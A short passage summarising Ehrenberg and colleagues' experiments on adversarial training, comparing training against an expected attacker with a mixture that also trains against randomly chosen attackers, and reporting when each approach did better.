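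Ehrenberg and colleagues also tried to limit the damage from a wrong assumption by training against the expected attacker some of the time and against randomly chosen others the rest of the time. When the expectation was correct, this mixture beat adversarial training even if 80% of the training used other attackers. When it was wrong, the mixture helped, but adversarial training was better against the most damaging alternative. The mixture did slightly better than adversarial training in one test where about 70% of the training used other attackers. In that test, the defender expected the wrong attacker but was right that the attacker wanted mistakes between groups.
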